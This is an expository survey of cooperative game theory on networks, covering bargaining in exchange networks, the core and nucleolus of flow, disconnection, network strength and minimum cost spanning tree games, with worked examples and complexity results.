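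Players can reach a balanced outcome without central calculation. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2009) proves that if pairs keep rebalancing their own deals, the payoffs converge to a balanced outcome whenever one exists. On the four-node path, if the two pairs start with equal splits and take turns rebalancing, node 2's share first moves to 3/4, then node 3's to 5/8, then node 2's to 11/16, and both approach 2/3. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (2009) points out two weaknesses. The bound on convergence time grows exponentially with network size, and the process begins only after partners have been chosen, although in real bargaining people choose partners and terms together.

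The match between balanced deals and the prekernel no longer holds in general when players can have several partners. *Network bargaining with general capacities* (Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann, 2013) constructs a network with an allocation that is in both the core and the prekernel but that no balanced set of deals can produce.

### Exchange networks in the laboratory

Sociologists had been running bargaining experiments on networks since the 1970s. In the standard design, each linked pair can divide 24 points, and each person can complete only one exchange per round. A simulation by Bonacich (2011), in *Exchange Networks*, shows how such rules can create power. In it, people left out of one round offer more in the next, and people who made a deal offer less. On a path of three people, one end is left out every round, so the two ends keep outbidding each other for a deal with the person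 in the middle.

*The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (Cook, Emerson and colleagues, 1983) compared centrality measures with power-dependence theory as predictors of who would gain power. In power-dependence theory, a person has power over partners who lack good alternatives. The theory's predictions were correct at nearly every point in laboratory experiments on five-person networks and at every point in a computer simulation of larger networks, while the centrality measures failed to predict who gained power.

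The five-node path shows why centrality measures can fail to predict power. Betweenness is higher for a node that lies on more routes between others, but nothing travels along a route in these experiments. A person's power depends instead on whether their partners can do without them. Cook and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion, suggesting that centrality might predict power in networks where an exchange with one partner does not rule out an exchange with another.

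In *The core as a solution to exclusionary networks*, Bienenstock and Bonacich (1992) proposed the core as a prediction for these experiments. It determines both who should trade and on what terms, and it extends easily to links of unequal value and people with several deals per round. They also predicted that people in networks with an empty core, such as the triangle, would have particular difficulty reaching agreement. With 24 points per exchange, the core gives all 24 to the middle of a three-node path or the centre of a star. On the four-node path, it allows an end node to get anything from 0 to 24.

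In a second paper, *Game theory models for exchange networks* (1993), they compared several solutions from cooperative game theory with experimental results and concluded that the game-theoretic approach was useful. *Network Exchange as a Cooperative Game* (Bienenstock and Bonacich, 1997) compared sociologists' algorithms with the kernel, which in matching games is the same as the prekernel. When the core is non-empty, the balanced outcomes are the kernel allocations that lie in the core.

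Whitmeyer objects that the experiments run for many rounds, while the core describes a single one. On a three-node path, the middle and one end can guarantee themselves 24 points in every round only by trading with each other every time. That shuts out the other end, and without a rival, the end that trades has no reason to give the middle all 24 points. He proposes a larger core in which the two ends take turns sitting out. The middle can then average anything from 0 to 24 points per round, and each end anything from 0 to 12.

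This larger core rules out very little, and Whitmeyer's argument for it is inconsistent. Whitmeyer excludes lasting agreements between two partners because nobody can enforce them, but the rotation among the ends is also hard to enforce. The end whose turn it is to sit out can gain immediately by offering the middle a slightly better deal. Whitmeyer correctly replies that such undercutting would eventually ruin the bargaining position of both ends, but competitors often undercut each other anyway.

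The largest of these experiments tests the size of the predicted differences. Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010), in *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, placed 36 people on 36-node networks. Each linked pair had 60 seconds to agree on how to split $2, and each person had a limit on the number of deals. There were 18 combinations of network and limits, with three trials of each. Participants closed 1,271 deals, 423 of them equal splits. The average split was about 60:40.

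Position affected the results in the directions the theory suggests. On three irregular networks where everyone could make one deal, a person's share had a correlation of 0.59 with their number of neighbours and −0.60 with their neighbours' average number of neighbours. Another network made it possible to test whether position matters beyond direct neighbours. Degree could not distinguish six of the people in it, because each had six neighbours and all of those neighbours had seven. Three of the six competed for their partners with people who had nobody else to trade with, and they got 35% of each deal on average, while the other three got 57%.

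The differences were often far from the predicted size. In any balanced outcome, a person with two or more neighbours who have no other links gets practically everything, as the centre of a star does. On the three irregular networks, at least 30 deals should therefore have given one side 98% or more. Only six did, and only ten gave one side more than 90%.

In another network, Chakraborty and colleagues arranged the players in a grid that wrapped around at the edges, with limits of one deal and three deals alternating like the colors on a chessboard. The 18 people with a limit of three could make up to 54 deals in total, but the 18 people they could trade with could make only 18. The core therefore contains a single allocation, which gives the entire $2 of every deal to the person with a limit of one. In the experiment, these people got 68%. As on the star, a higher limit weakened a player's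 position, but much less than the core implies.

The nucleolus predicted the results better where it is an equal split. When everyone on the grid had a limit of one, the average split was about 54:46. In an earlier session, participants could use all their links, so the game was the link-weight game, whose nucleolus divides every link equally. They split 82% of those deals exactly in half. These results support the nucleolus less than they seem to, because people who prefer fair splits would behave the same way. That preference would also explain why the splits on the other networks were less extreme than predicted.

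The participants also failed to form all the pairs that the core requires. They closed 92.1% of the largest possible number of deals, about as many as a procedure that picks available links at random. More than half of the lost value came from neighbours who were both still free to deal but did not agree on a split. Individual differences also mattered. Participants who took longer to close their deals tended to gain more from them (correlation 0.67), although the experimenters assigned positions at random in every game.

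## Links as players: carrying flow, blocking paths and holding a network together

In a matching game the players are nodes, and the links only determine who can deal with whom. But a pipeline, road or cable often has its own owner, and it can be useful to know which links matter most. Three families of games treat the links as players, so the nucleolus gives each link a score. In a flow game, a group of links is worth the amount it can carry from a source to a sink. In a disconnection game, it is worth the number of separate barriers it can put between the source and the sink. In a network strength game, it is worth the number of separate ways it can connect all the nodes.

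All three can be compared on one small network. It has two short routes from its source s to its sink t, s→a→t and s→b→t, and one long route, s→c→d→t. Four of its seven links are on the short routes and three are on the long one.

### Flow games

Ehud Kalai and Eitan Zemel introduced flow games in 1982. Each link has a capacity, and a coalition is worth the largest flow from the source to the sink that its links can carry. If every capacity is 1, that worth is the largest number of routes the coalition can form without using any link twice. The example network is worth 3, one unit for each route.

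A cut is a set of links that every route from the source to the sink must cross. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. In the example, a minimum cut contains one link from each route, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 minimum cuts.

Suppose every link has capacity 1, and we give 1 to each link of a minimum cut and nothing to the others. Every route crosses the cut, so a coalition that can form j separate routes receives at least j, and the allocation is in the core. The core consists of exactly these allocations and their weighted averages.

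To see why, we can treat each link's payoff in a core allocation as its length. Every route is worth 1 by itself, so its length is at least 1. If r is a random number between 0 and 1, the links that lead from a node within distance r of the source to a node farther away form a cut. A link of length x is in this cut with probability at most x, so the expected number of links in the cut is at most the total payoff v(N). But no cut has fewer than v(N) links, so every cut that can arise this way is a minimum cut. Each link is then in the random cut with probability equal to its payoff, which makes the allocation an average of minimum cuts.

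In the example, the core gives exactly 1 to each route and allows any division among the route's links. Only routes and single links matter for the nucleolus, because any other coalition splits into separate routes and leftover links, and its excess is the sum of theirs. Coalitions in a matching game split into pairs and single players in the same way. Routes have an excess of 0 at every core allocation, so the nucleolus gives the links on each route equal payoffs. A link on a short route gets 1/2 and a link on a long route gets 1/3. The Shapley value is the same, because each route has a Harsanyi dividend of 1, which its links share equally.

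Xiaotie Deng, Qizhi Fang and Xiaoxun Sun showed in 2006 that the nucleolus of every unit-capacity flow game can be computed in polynomial time. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when capacities differ.

When capacities are unequal, the core can contain allocations that are not averages of those given by minimum cuts. In a network of three links, link A has capacity 2 and leads from the source to a junction, and links B and C have capacity 1 each and lead from the junction to the sink. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} are worth 1 each, and the whole network is worth 2. The minimum cuts, {A} and {B, C}, give the core allocations (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The core also contains (1, 1, 0), which is not an average of those two. Because both routes use link A, the excess of the whole network is no longer a sum of the excesses of separate routes. The nucleolus is (1, 1/2, 1/2), since this is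 the link-weight game on a star with two leaves. In general, when capacities are unequal, even testing whether an allocation is in the core is NP-hard.

The core is still never empty, because giving each link of a minimum cut its capacity always produces a core allocation. Kalai and Zemel proved the much stronger result that, if players may own several links, flow games are exactly the games with non-negative values in which every coalition, treated as a game of its own, has a non-empty core. A wide range of economic situations can therefore be written as flow games, including the assignment games of Shapley and Shubik.

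Lu and colleagues point to a partial way around the hardness. In a 2024 paper, Gangam, Garg and others consider only the core allocations that come from minimum cuts and select a fair one in polynomial time, even when capacities differ.

### Links that anyone can use

Some roads and Internet exchange points are open to everyone. Flow games can include such links as public arcs (an arc is a directed link), which no one owns and every coalition can use. Public arcs resemble the backbone servers of the vertex connectivity game.

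Public arcs can make the core empty. Suppose two private links, P and Q, lead from the source to a junction, and a public arc of capacity 1 leads from there to the sink. Either link can deliver one unit alone, but together they can still deliver only one. Hans Reijnierse and colleagues proved in 1996 that, with unit capacities, the core is non-empty exactly when some minimum cut contains no public arc. The core then consists of the weighted averages of those cuts. In this example, the only minimum cut is the public arc, so the core is empty.

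Potters, Reijnierse and Biswas gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the nucleolus in 2006, but it works only when the core is non-empty. Lu and colleagues removed this condition twenty years later.

A simplified version of their example adds a private link D directly from the source to the sink. P, Q and D are now worth 1 each, P and Q together are still worth 1, and D with either or both of the others is worth 2. The excesses of P and the pair {Q, D} add up to 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so at least one of them is −1/2 or lower. The same holds for Q and {P, D}. The smallest excess can therefore be no higher than −1/2, and it reaches −1/2 only if P and Q get 1/2 each and D gets 1, so this is the nucleolus. P and Q compete for the public arc and split the unit it carries, while D gets the whole unit that it carries itself.

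To find the least core in general, Lu and colleagues replace the list of coalitions with a list of possible flows. The private links used by a flow that delivers j units should together receive at least j + ε. An ordinary minimum-cost flow algorithm can find the flow that falls furthest short of this requirement, if each private link's cost is set to its payoff and each delivered unit has a cost of −1.

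The least core can be described by prices at the nodes, with a price of 1 at the source and 0 at the sink. A private link that some but not all of the worst-treated flows use gets the drop in price from its start to its end, and every other private link gets nothing. In the example, the junction has a price of 1/2, so P and Q get 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 each and D gets 1 − 0 = 1. The price also drops by 1/2 along the public arc, which has no owner to collect it, and this uncollected amount equals the shortfall of the worst-treated coalitions.

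For the later rounds, the general theorem on separation oracles implies that it is enough to find the worst-treated coalition whose vector lies outside a given linear subspace L. Lu and colleagues show that this coalition consists of the private links of some flow, possibly with one idle link added.

The main task is then to find the minimum-cost flow outside L. The algorithm starts with the minimum-cost flow overall. If that flow lies in L, the algorithm looks for the minimum-cost change of route that leads out of L. To recognise such a change, it assigns whole numbers to the links so that the totals along a change are all zero exactly when the change stays in L. It then finds shortest paths in an enlarged network, where each node also records the running total modulo a small prime. A non-zero total of limited size cannot be divisible by every prime on a long enough list, so checking a modest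 number of primes is enough.

Lu and colleagues treat networks with a total value of 1 separately. If the core is empty, the largest shortfall is 1 − 1/k, the same formula as in the connectivity game with two primary servers, but k is now the smallest number of private links that form a cut. The nucleolus is 1/k times the nucleolus of a network with k copies of every public arc, which has a non-empty core. With only P and Q, k is 2. Two copies of the public arc would let each link deliver its own unit and earn 1, so each gets 1/2 in the original game.

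The method for larger totals uses the ellipsoid method, and nobody has yet found a purely combinatorial algorithm for networks with an empty core.

### Disconnection games

*Network Disconnection Games* (Baïou and Barahona, 2016) studies the opposite task, blocking paths. An adversary wants to travel from s to t, and the owner of each link can put a checkpoint on it. A checkpoint detects the adversary only with some probability, so detection is more likely if the adversary has to cross several. The value of a coalition is the largest number of cuts it contains that have no link in common. In a path disruption game, by contrast, a second barrier adds nothing to a coalition's value.

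This value also equals the smallest number of the coalition's checkpoints on any route. Every route crosses each of the separate cuts at a different checkpoint, so the number of cuts cannot be larger. To show that it is not smaller, let the coalition's links have length 1 and all other links length 0. For each i from 0 up to one less than the distance of t, the links that lead from nodes at distance i or less to nodes farther away form a cut. These cuts contain only the coalition's links, and no two of them share a link.

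The whole network is therefore worth k, the number of links on a shortest route. In the example, k = 2. The first links of all the routes form one cut, the last links form another, and c→d is in neither.

Only cuts and single links matter for the core, since a coalition that contains j separate cuts receives at least j if each cut receives at least 1 and no payoff is negative. If we treat the payoffs as capacities, every cut has a capacity of at least 1, so by the max-flow min-cut theorem one unit can flow from s to t. This unit splits among routes that each have at least k links, so the flow uses a total capacity of at least k. The payoffs add up to exactly k, so no capacity is left over and every route in use is a shortest one.

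The core allocations are thus the ways to send one unit from s to t along shortest routes, with each link getting the amount it carries. In the example, each link on the route through a gets some amount p between 0 and 1, each link on the route through b gets 1 − p, and the links on the long route get nothing. The core of the flow game comes from minimum cuts rather than shortest routes.

This core also applies to a game in which an attacker chooses a cut and occupies all its links, and an inspector can inspect only one link. If inspecting an occupied link always reveals the attacker, the inspector's best strategies are the core allocations divided by k. In the example, the inspector catches the attacker half the time. If inspecting an occupied link e succeeds only with probability qₑ, Baïou and Barahona show that the inspector should give each link e a length of 1/qₑ, find a shortest route,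 and inspect the route's links with probabilities proportional to their lengths. Finding this strategy takes one run of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

### From the core to the nucleolus by minimum cuts

When the shortest route has at least two links, the optimal solutions of the first linear program make up the whole core, because k separate cuts always receive exactly 1 each. Baïou and Barahona show that only the inequalities for single links are needed in the later rounds, not those for cuts.

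This is because the core allocations are flows. For any group of nodes that contains s but not t, the flow out of the group exceeds the flow back in by exactly 1. The excess of the cut formed by the outgoing links therefore equals the total payoff of the links that lead back into the group. If the cut's payoff is not yet fixed, the payoff of at least one of these returning links is not fixed either. The cut's excess is at least as large as that link's payoff, which has its own inequality.

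Each round then finds the largest λ for which one unit can flow along shortest routes with at least λ on every free link, while the fixed links keep their amounts. For any trial value of λ, a minimum-cut algorithm either finds such a flow or returns a group of nodes whose links would have to carry more than is available. If it returns a group, that group gives a smaller value of λ to try next.

If we start with λ = 2 in the example, the two short-route links into t must together carry at least 4 units. Only one unit arrives, so λ can be at most 1/2. At λ = 1/2 the flow exists, with half a unit on each short route. The nucleolus therefore gives 1/2 to each short-route link and nothing to the long-route links.

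If b has a second, parallel link to t, three links lead into t on shortest routes, so λ is at most 1/3. The flow then sends 1/3 through a and 2/3 through b. The link from s to b, which two shortest routes share, gets 2/3 and now ranks first, while every other link on a shortest route gets 1/3.

Some networks need more rounds. If three parallel links lead from s to a middle node and two lead from there to t, the first search stops at λ = 1/3 and fixes the payoffs of those three links. The second search gives 1/2 to each of the other two. A network with m links needs at most m searches, and each search takes at most m minimum-cut computations. With n nodes, the total running time is on the order of m³n log(n²/m). Baïou and Barahona add, without giving details, that similar results hold for undirected networks and for checkpoints on nodes.

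The core can be empty if the game estimates the chance of detection instead of counting cuts. Suppose a single route has two links, and a checkpoint on either link detects the adversary half the time. One checkpoint is worth 1/2 and both together are worth 3/4, so the core is empty. If the game counts cuts, each checkpoint is worth 1 and both together are worth 2, so the core is (1, 1). Counting cuts makes the division stable because it ignores that a second checkpoint adds less than the first.

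### Holding a whole network together

Flow and disconnection games concern only one source and one sink, whereas in the network strength game a coalition must connect all the nodes. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the nodes without forming a loop, and a coalition is worth the largest number of spanning trees it can form without using any link twice. Baïou and Barahona introduced the game under this name in *Network strength games* (2020), but they had already analysed its core in a 2015 report, *On Some Spanning Tree Games*, where they called it the "tree-packing game".

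The game takes its name from a measure of how hard a network is to break up. Divide the nodes into p ≥ 2 groups, count the links between different groups, and divide by p − 1. The strength σ is the smallest ratio that any division gives:

σ = min (number of links between groups) / (p − 1).

Every spanning tree contains at least p − 1 links between the groups, so the maximum number of spanning trees that share no links cannot exceed σ. William Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams proved independently in 1961 that it equals σ rounded down to a whole number.

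The core is non-empty exactly when σ is a whole number. A core allocation must give every spanning tree a total of at least 1. By linear programming duality, the smallest total allocation that does so equals the value of the best packing of part-time trees, which is σ. The players have only σ rounded down to divide, which is enough only if σ is whole. In that case, each division with the smallest ratio yields a core allocation that gives 1/(p − 1) to every link between its groups and nothing to the links within them. The core consists of the weighted averages of these allocations.

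A network of three nodes u, v and w shows the possibilities. One link joins w to u, one joins w to v, and one, two or three parallel links join u to v.

| Links between u and v | Strength | Separate spanning trees | Nucleolus: each link between u and v | Nucleolus: each link to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With two links between u and v, dividing the nodes into three single nodes gives a ratio of 4/2 = 2, and separating w from the other two gives 2/1 = 2. The first division gives 1/2 to every link, and the second gives 1 to each link to w. So in the core, each link between u and v gets some amount α between 0 and 1/2, and each link to w gets 1 − α. The smallest excesses that depend on α are α, for a single link between u and v, and 2(1 − α) − 1 = 1 − 2α, for the tree formed by the two links to w. They are equal at α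 = 1/3.

### How the nucleolus ranks links in the strength game

*Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that shows where such rankings come from. The method starts with a largest possible set of spanning trees that share no links. For a link e in one of these trees and a link f outside that tree, it draws an arrow from e to f if replacing e with f gives another spanning tree. In the core, the payoffs of the links in each chosen tree add up to exactly 1, and those in the new tree add up to at least 1, so f's payoff is at least as large as e's.

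Links that none of the chosen trees use get nothing in the core. A link therefore also gets nothing if a chain of arrows leads from it to an unused link. If every link must get nothing, the core is empty. Otherwise, the remaining links form blocks. Two links are in the same block, and have equal payoffs, if chains of arrows lead both ways between them.

To find the nucleolus, sort the blocks into layers. Layer 1 contains the blocks that no arrow enters from another remaining block. Remove them, and the blocks that no arrow now enters form layer 2, and so on. If layer i contains nᵢ links and there are t layers, each link in layer i gets

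i · v(N) / (n₁ + 2n₂ + … + t·nₜ).

In the network with two links between u and v, a tree can replace one of those links with a link to w, but it cannot replace a link to w with a second link between u and v, because that would cut off w. The two links between u and v therefore form layer 1, and the two links to w form layer 2. The formula gives each link in layer 1 a share of 2/(2 + 2·2) = 1/3 and each link in layer 2 a share of 2/3. With three links between u and v, one is always unused, so all three get nothing.

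The ranking thus favours links that few others can replace. It also agrees with how much the strength falls when a link is removed. In the network with two links between u and v, removing one of them lowers the strength from 2 to 3/2, and removing a link to w lowers it to 1. With three links between u and v, removing one of them does not lower the strength. But a link's payoff depends only on the number of its layer, so a link with three times the payoff of another is not necessarily three times as important.

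The 2020 algorithm of Baïou and Barahona computes the nucleolus only when the core is non-empty. Liu and colleagues also cover an empty core, where they start from a best packing of part-time trees. Every spanning tree then gets at least v(N)/σ in the least core, and the worst-treated coalition falls short of its value by

v(N) − v(N)²/σ.

The arrows and layers work as before, with links that are not in use full-time treated like unused ones.

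Suppose there are two links between u and v, two between u and w, and one between v and w. The strength is 5/2, so the five links form two separate trees and the core is empty. Every link can replace every other through some chain of swaps, so all five get 2/5. Any four of them can form two trees but receive 8/5, which is 2/5 too little, as the formula predicts.

When the whole network contains only one separate spanning tree, the strength game is the spanning connectivity game. Aziz and colleagues showed how to compute that game's nucleolus in 2009, so the new cases are those with an empty core and a total of 2 or more. Aziz and colleagues also left open how a sender who chooses a spanning tree can best avoid a wiretapper who taps one link. Baïou and Barahona showed in 2015 that the sender should draw a tree at random from a best packing of part-time trees, with each tree's probability proportional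 to its running time. In a triangle, the sender chooses each of the three trees with probability 1/3, and the wiretapper intercepts the signal two thirds of the time.

In a game from the same 2015 report, a coalition of links is worth the number of additional pieces the network falls into when those links are removed. The game is convex, since removing a link creates at least as many new pieces when more links have already gone. Its core consists of the allocations that give 1 to each link of a spanning tree and 0 to the others, and the weighted averages of these allocations. In the three-node network with two links between u and v, the nucleolus is the same as in the strength game, with 1/3 for each of those links and 2/3 for each link to w.

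### Beyond spanning trees

The method of swapping links uses only one property of spanning trees, which they share with the bases of any matroid. A matroid is a finite set in which some subsets are called independent. Any part of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set that is not already in the smaller one can be added to it while keeping it independent. The largest independent sets, called bases, all have the same size. If the elements are the links of a connected network and a set is independent when it contains no loop, the bases are the spanning trees.

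In the matroid packing game, the elements are the players, and a coalition is worth the largest number of disjoint bases it contains. For example, the players can be workers and a base can be a team that covers every task. All the results on cores, blocks and layers also hold for this game. The nucleolus can be computed in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty, if there is a fast way to test whether a set is independent.

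A second extension, the S-T transversal game of Liu, Xiao and Fang, divides the nodes into two classes, S and T, such as suppliers and customers. A connector is a set of links through which every supplier can reach some customer and every customer some supplier. The players are the links, and a coalition is worth the number of separate connectors it contains. If one class has only one node, every other node must be able to reach it, so the smallest connectors are spanning trees and the game is the strength game.

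The core is non-empty exactly when part-time connectors cannot do better than full-time ones. In that case, the nucleolus comes from two sets of layers, one for the suppliers and one for the customers. Each link's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one for helping to connect the suppliers and one for helping to connect the customers.

In one example, three suppliers are all linked to each other, three customers are all linked to each other, and each supplier is linked to a different customer. This network of nine links contains two separate connectors. In every core allocation, a link between suppliers gets p, a link between customers gets q, and a link between a supplier and a customer gets p + q, where p + q = 1/3. The nucleolus sets p = q = 1/6. The supplier-customer links serve both purposes, so they get twice the payoff of the others and rank first. So far the method requires a non-empty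 core.

### What the scores say about importance

Baïou and Barahona explicitly present the nucleolus as a way to find important links. In the strength game, it is meant to show the relative importance of links for forming a strong network. In the related game of their paper *An algorithm to compute the nucleolus of shortest path games*, a coalition earns a reward for connecting s and t but pays for each link it uses, and the nucleolus is meant to reflect how much each link matters for the connection. The most practical advice is in *Network disconnection games*, the 2022 journal version of the disconnection paper, which recommends placing checkpoints on the links with the largest payoffs when it isn't possible to place one on every link.

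The network with two short routes and one long one shows how much the answer depends on the game. In the table, the strength game uses the same network with undirected links.

| | Flow game: nucleolus | Disconnection game: nucleolus | Disconnection game: Shapley value | Strength game: nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each short-route link | 1/2 | 1/2 | 57/140 | 1/7 |
| Each long-route link | 1/3 | 0 | 13/105 | 1/7 |

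The strength of this network is 7/5, and only the division into six single nodes attains it, so all seven links get the same payoff. The three long-route links get nothing in the disconnection game because two separate cuts use only two of them, so removing any one leaves the total at 2.

The advice about checkpoints can fail badly here. Someone with four checkpoints who follows the ranking would put all of them on the short routes, and the adversary could take the long route. In the game, these four links together have value 0, while three links, one on each route, have value 1. The Shapley value does not help, since it ranks the same four links highest. As in the opening example of parcels and moles, the members of a good group need not have the best individual scores.

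The recommendation is safer if the adversary always takes a shortest route, an assumption that the journal version mentions when it explains the value function. The long-route links then don't affect detection, so a score of 0 is appropriate. But an adversary who knows where the checkpoints are has good reason to take a detour.

The 2016 paper does not test the ranking on any network. It proves that the nucleolus can be computed quickly, but assumes that it measures importance. The work on public arcs and on S-T transversals uses only small invented examples. A simple test would be to choose locations for a limited number of checkpoints on a real road network using the nucleolus, betweenness and a direct search for the best group, then compare how many checkpoints an adversary could avoid under each method.

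## Sharing the cost of a connecting network: spanning tree games

In the network strength game, the links already exist and a coalition is worth the number of spanning trees it can form. Often, though, the network has yet to be built, and the people who need it must pay for a single tree. For example, several households may want electricity from one power station, and each can connect directly or through a neighbour. The minimum cost spanning tree game, which Claus and Kleitman introduced, describes how they might share the cost.

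One node is the source s, and all the others are players. Every possible link has a cost. The cost c(S) of a coalition S is the cost of the cheapest tree that connects its members to the source without passing through anyone outside S. Since xᵢ is now a payment, the inequalities change direction:

core = { x : x(N) = c(N), and x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S }.

The excess of S is c(S) − x(S), the amount its members save compared with building their own network. The definition of the nucleolus does not change. Individual rationality means that nobody pays more than the cost of connecting alone.

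### Bird's rule

In 1976 Charles Bird proposed dividing the cost by finding the cheapest tree that connects everyone to the source and charging each player for the first link on their path to it. Exactly one player pays for each link, so the payments add up to c(N).

These payments are always in the core. Let bᵢ be player i's payment, and take the cheapest tree for some coalition S. For each player outside S, add the link that this player pays for. From any outsider, these links lead to the source or a member of S, so the enlarged network connects everyone. It costs c(S) + b(N ∖ S), which cannot be less than c(N) = b(N). Therefore b(S) ≤ c(S).

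Suppose two players can link to the source at costs of 2 and 3, and to each other at a cost of 1. The cheapest tree connects player 1 to the source and player 2 to player 1, for a total of 3. Under Bird's rule, player 1 pays 2 and player 2 pays 1, so player 2 pays less despite being farther from the source and relying on player 1. In the core, player 1 can pay any amount x₁ from 0 to 2, and player 2 pays the rest, x₂ = 3 − x₁. The two players' excesses are 2 − x₁ and 3 − x₂ = x₁, which are equal at x₁ = 1, so the nucleolus is (1, 2).

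*Complexity Aspects of Cooperative Games* (Paulusma, 2001) describes Granot and Huberman's procedure for shifting costs away from a player i whom others connect through. Player i's payment drops to what i adds to the total cost, c(N) − c(N ∖ {i}), and the players directly behind i pay for the links they would need without i. The result is still in the core. Here, the total cost is 3 with or without player 1, so the payments become (0, 3). The nucleolus is halfway between this allocation and Bird's.

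Bird's rule can divide the cost much more unevenly. In one of Paulusma's examples, connecting to the source costs 10 for player 1 and 11 each for players 2 and 3, and connecting any two players costs 1. Bird's rule charges (10, 1, 1). The excesses of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} are x₁, x₂ − 1 and x₃ − 1. They add up to 10, so the smallest of them is as large as possible when all three equal 10/3. The nucleolus is therefore (10/3, 13/3, 13/3).

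### Why checking is harder than finding

The cheapest tree is easy to find by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining link that does not create a loop, so Bird's rule gives a core allocation quickly. But Faigle, Fekete, Hochstättler and Kern proved in 1997 that testing whether a given allocation is in the core is coNP-complete.

An allocation is outside the core if some tree containing the source costs less than its players pay. The hard part of finding such a tree is deciding which players to include as relays, since a player who pays little may still provide a cheap route for others.

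The proof uses the exact cover problem. Given 3q items and a list of sets with three items each, the question is whether some q of the sets contain every item exactly once. This problem is NP-complete. The network has a player for each item, a player for each set, and two more players, the hub and the gate. Gangam, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games*, give the costs and payments:

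| Player | Payment | Cost of a link towards the source |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | q + 2 | q + 1, to a set that contains it |
| Each set | q | q to the hub, or q + 1 to the gate |
| Hub | 0 | q + 1, to the gate |
| Gate | 0 | 2q − 1, to the source |

In a coalition that includes the gate but not the hub, each item pays 1 more than its link costs, each set pays 1 less, and the gate's link costs 2q − 1. If the coalition has all 3q items and k sets that cover them, it overpays by 3q − k − (2q − 1) = q + 1 − k. This is positive only if k is at most q, which requires an exact cover. A coalition that leaves out items cannot overpay, because each set can connect at most three. If the coalition includes the hub, the sets pay exactly what their links cost. The hub's and gate's links together cost 3q, which is the most that the items can overpay, so the coalition as a whole cannot overpay. The allocation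 is therefore outside the core exactly when an exact cover exists.

Faigle, Kern and Kuipers proved that the nucleolus is NP-hard to compute. Paulusma shows that even finding a least-core allocation is NP-hard, using the same network. If each item is in at least two sets, q is large enough, and the smallest cover has k sets with k at most q + 2, every least-core allocation charges each item

q + 1 + (k + 2q − 1)/(k + 3q + 2).

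A single item's payment therefore reveals k, which is NP-hard to find. The nucleolus is in the least core, so it reveals k too.

The Shapley value is also hard to compute exactly. Ando proved that it is #P-hard. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time scheme for approximating it in savings games, where a coalition is worth what its members save by connecting together instead of separately.

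In *Core stability recognition for minimum-cost spanning tree games*, Dvořák, Kakatelis and Knop (2026) look for restrictions that make core testing easier. Limiting each node to three links does not help, nor does requiring every cost and payment to be 0 or 1. The test is fast when only a few players pay anything, because one can go through every group of paying players and find the cheapest tree that connects them, using the others as free relays. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of paying players. Core testing is also fast on networks of small treewidth and takes linear time on trees.

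### When the network is a tree

The nucleolus is easy to compute in a standard tree game, where a fixed tree gives each player only one route to the source. A coalition pays for every link on its members' routes and may pass through the nodes of players outside it. The game is convex. *The nucleolus of a standard tree game revisited* (Maschler, Potters and Reijnierse, 2009) shows that the nucleolus depends only on the coalitions that leave out one player or one whole branch.

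Nimrod Megiddo gave the first algorithm in 1978. It uses trunks, where a trunk is a part of the tree that contains the source, at least one other node, and every node on the way from its nodes to the source. For each trunk, the algorithm divides the total cost of the trunk's links by the number of players in it plus the number of links leading out of it, not counting players at the source or outgoing links that start there. It then selects the trunk with the smallest ratio, or the largest such trunk if there is a tie. Each player counted in that trunk pays the ratio. The algorithm merges the trunk with the source, adds the ratio to the cost of each outgoing link it counted, and repeats.

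Maschler and colleagues give an algorithm that is easier to interpret. *The nucleolus and related notions in cooperative games* (Kinyó, 2026) presents it as a story about villagers painting the roads to a capital city. Each village is responsible for the next road towards the capital, but it sends one worker ahead to help on the following road, unless its own road leads directly to the capital. When a road is finished, the villagers behind it join the next village. Villagers stop once their whole route to the capital is painted, and each player's payment equals the time they spent painting.

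Suppose a, b and c live in a row, with a nearest the source. The links cost 4, 1 and 1, in order from the source. At first, a and b work on the link between the source and a, while c works on the link between a and b. After one unit of time, c has finished its link, and the link to the source has 2 units of work left. All three then work on it for 2/3 of a unit. Now a and b are done, having worked 5/3 each, and c spends one more unit on the last link. The nucleolus is therefore (5/3, 5/3, 8/3). Megiddo's method gives the same result, because the trunk containing a and b has the smallest ratio, 5/(2 + 1).

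In a standard tree game, players never pay less than those they pass through to reach the source, but they may pay the same, as b does here. Maschler and colleagues also prove that no remaining player pays less when others leave.

On a tree with q links, Megiddo's algorithm takes on the order of q³ steps. Galil reduced this to q log q. *The kernel/nucleolus of a standard tree game* (Granot, Maschler and colleagues, 1996) gives a method that takes linear time when the tree is a single row. *On the computation of the nucleolus of a cooperative game* extends Megiddo's result to some spanning tree games on more general networks.

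### Several routes to the source

Sziklai, Solymosi and Fleiner (2013), in *The Nucleolus of Directed Acyclic Graph Games*, allow players to have several routes. Links have a direction and never form a directed cycle, and coalitions may still pass through outsiders' nodes. The game is no longer convex in general. If every node without a free outgoing link has at least one resident, a core allocation still follows from a version of Bird's rule in which the residents of each node split the cost of its cheapest outgoing link.

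Without this condition the core can be empty, although Sziklai and colleagues state that it never is. Suppose there are three players and three uninhabited relay stations. Connecting a station to the source costs 1, and each pair of players has free links to a different station. Any pair can connect for 1, but all three players need two stations, which cost 2. If no pair pays more than 1, all three together pay at most 3/2, which is less than 2, so the core is empty.

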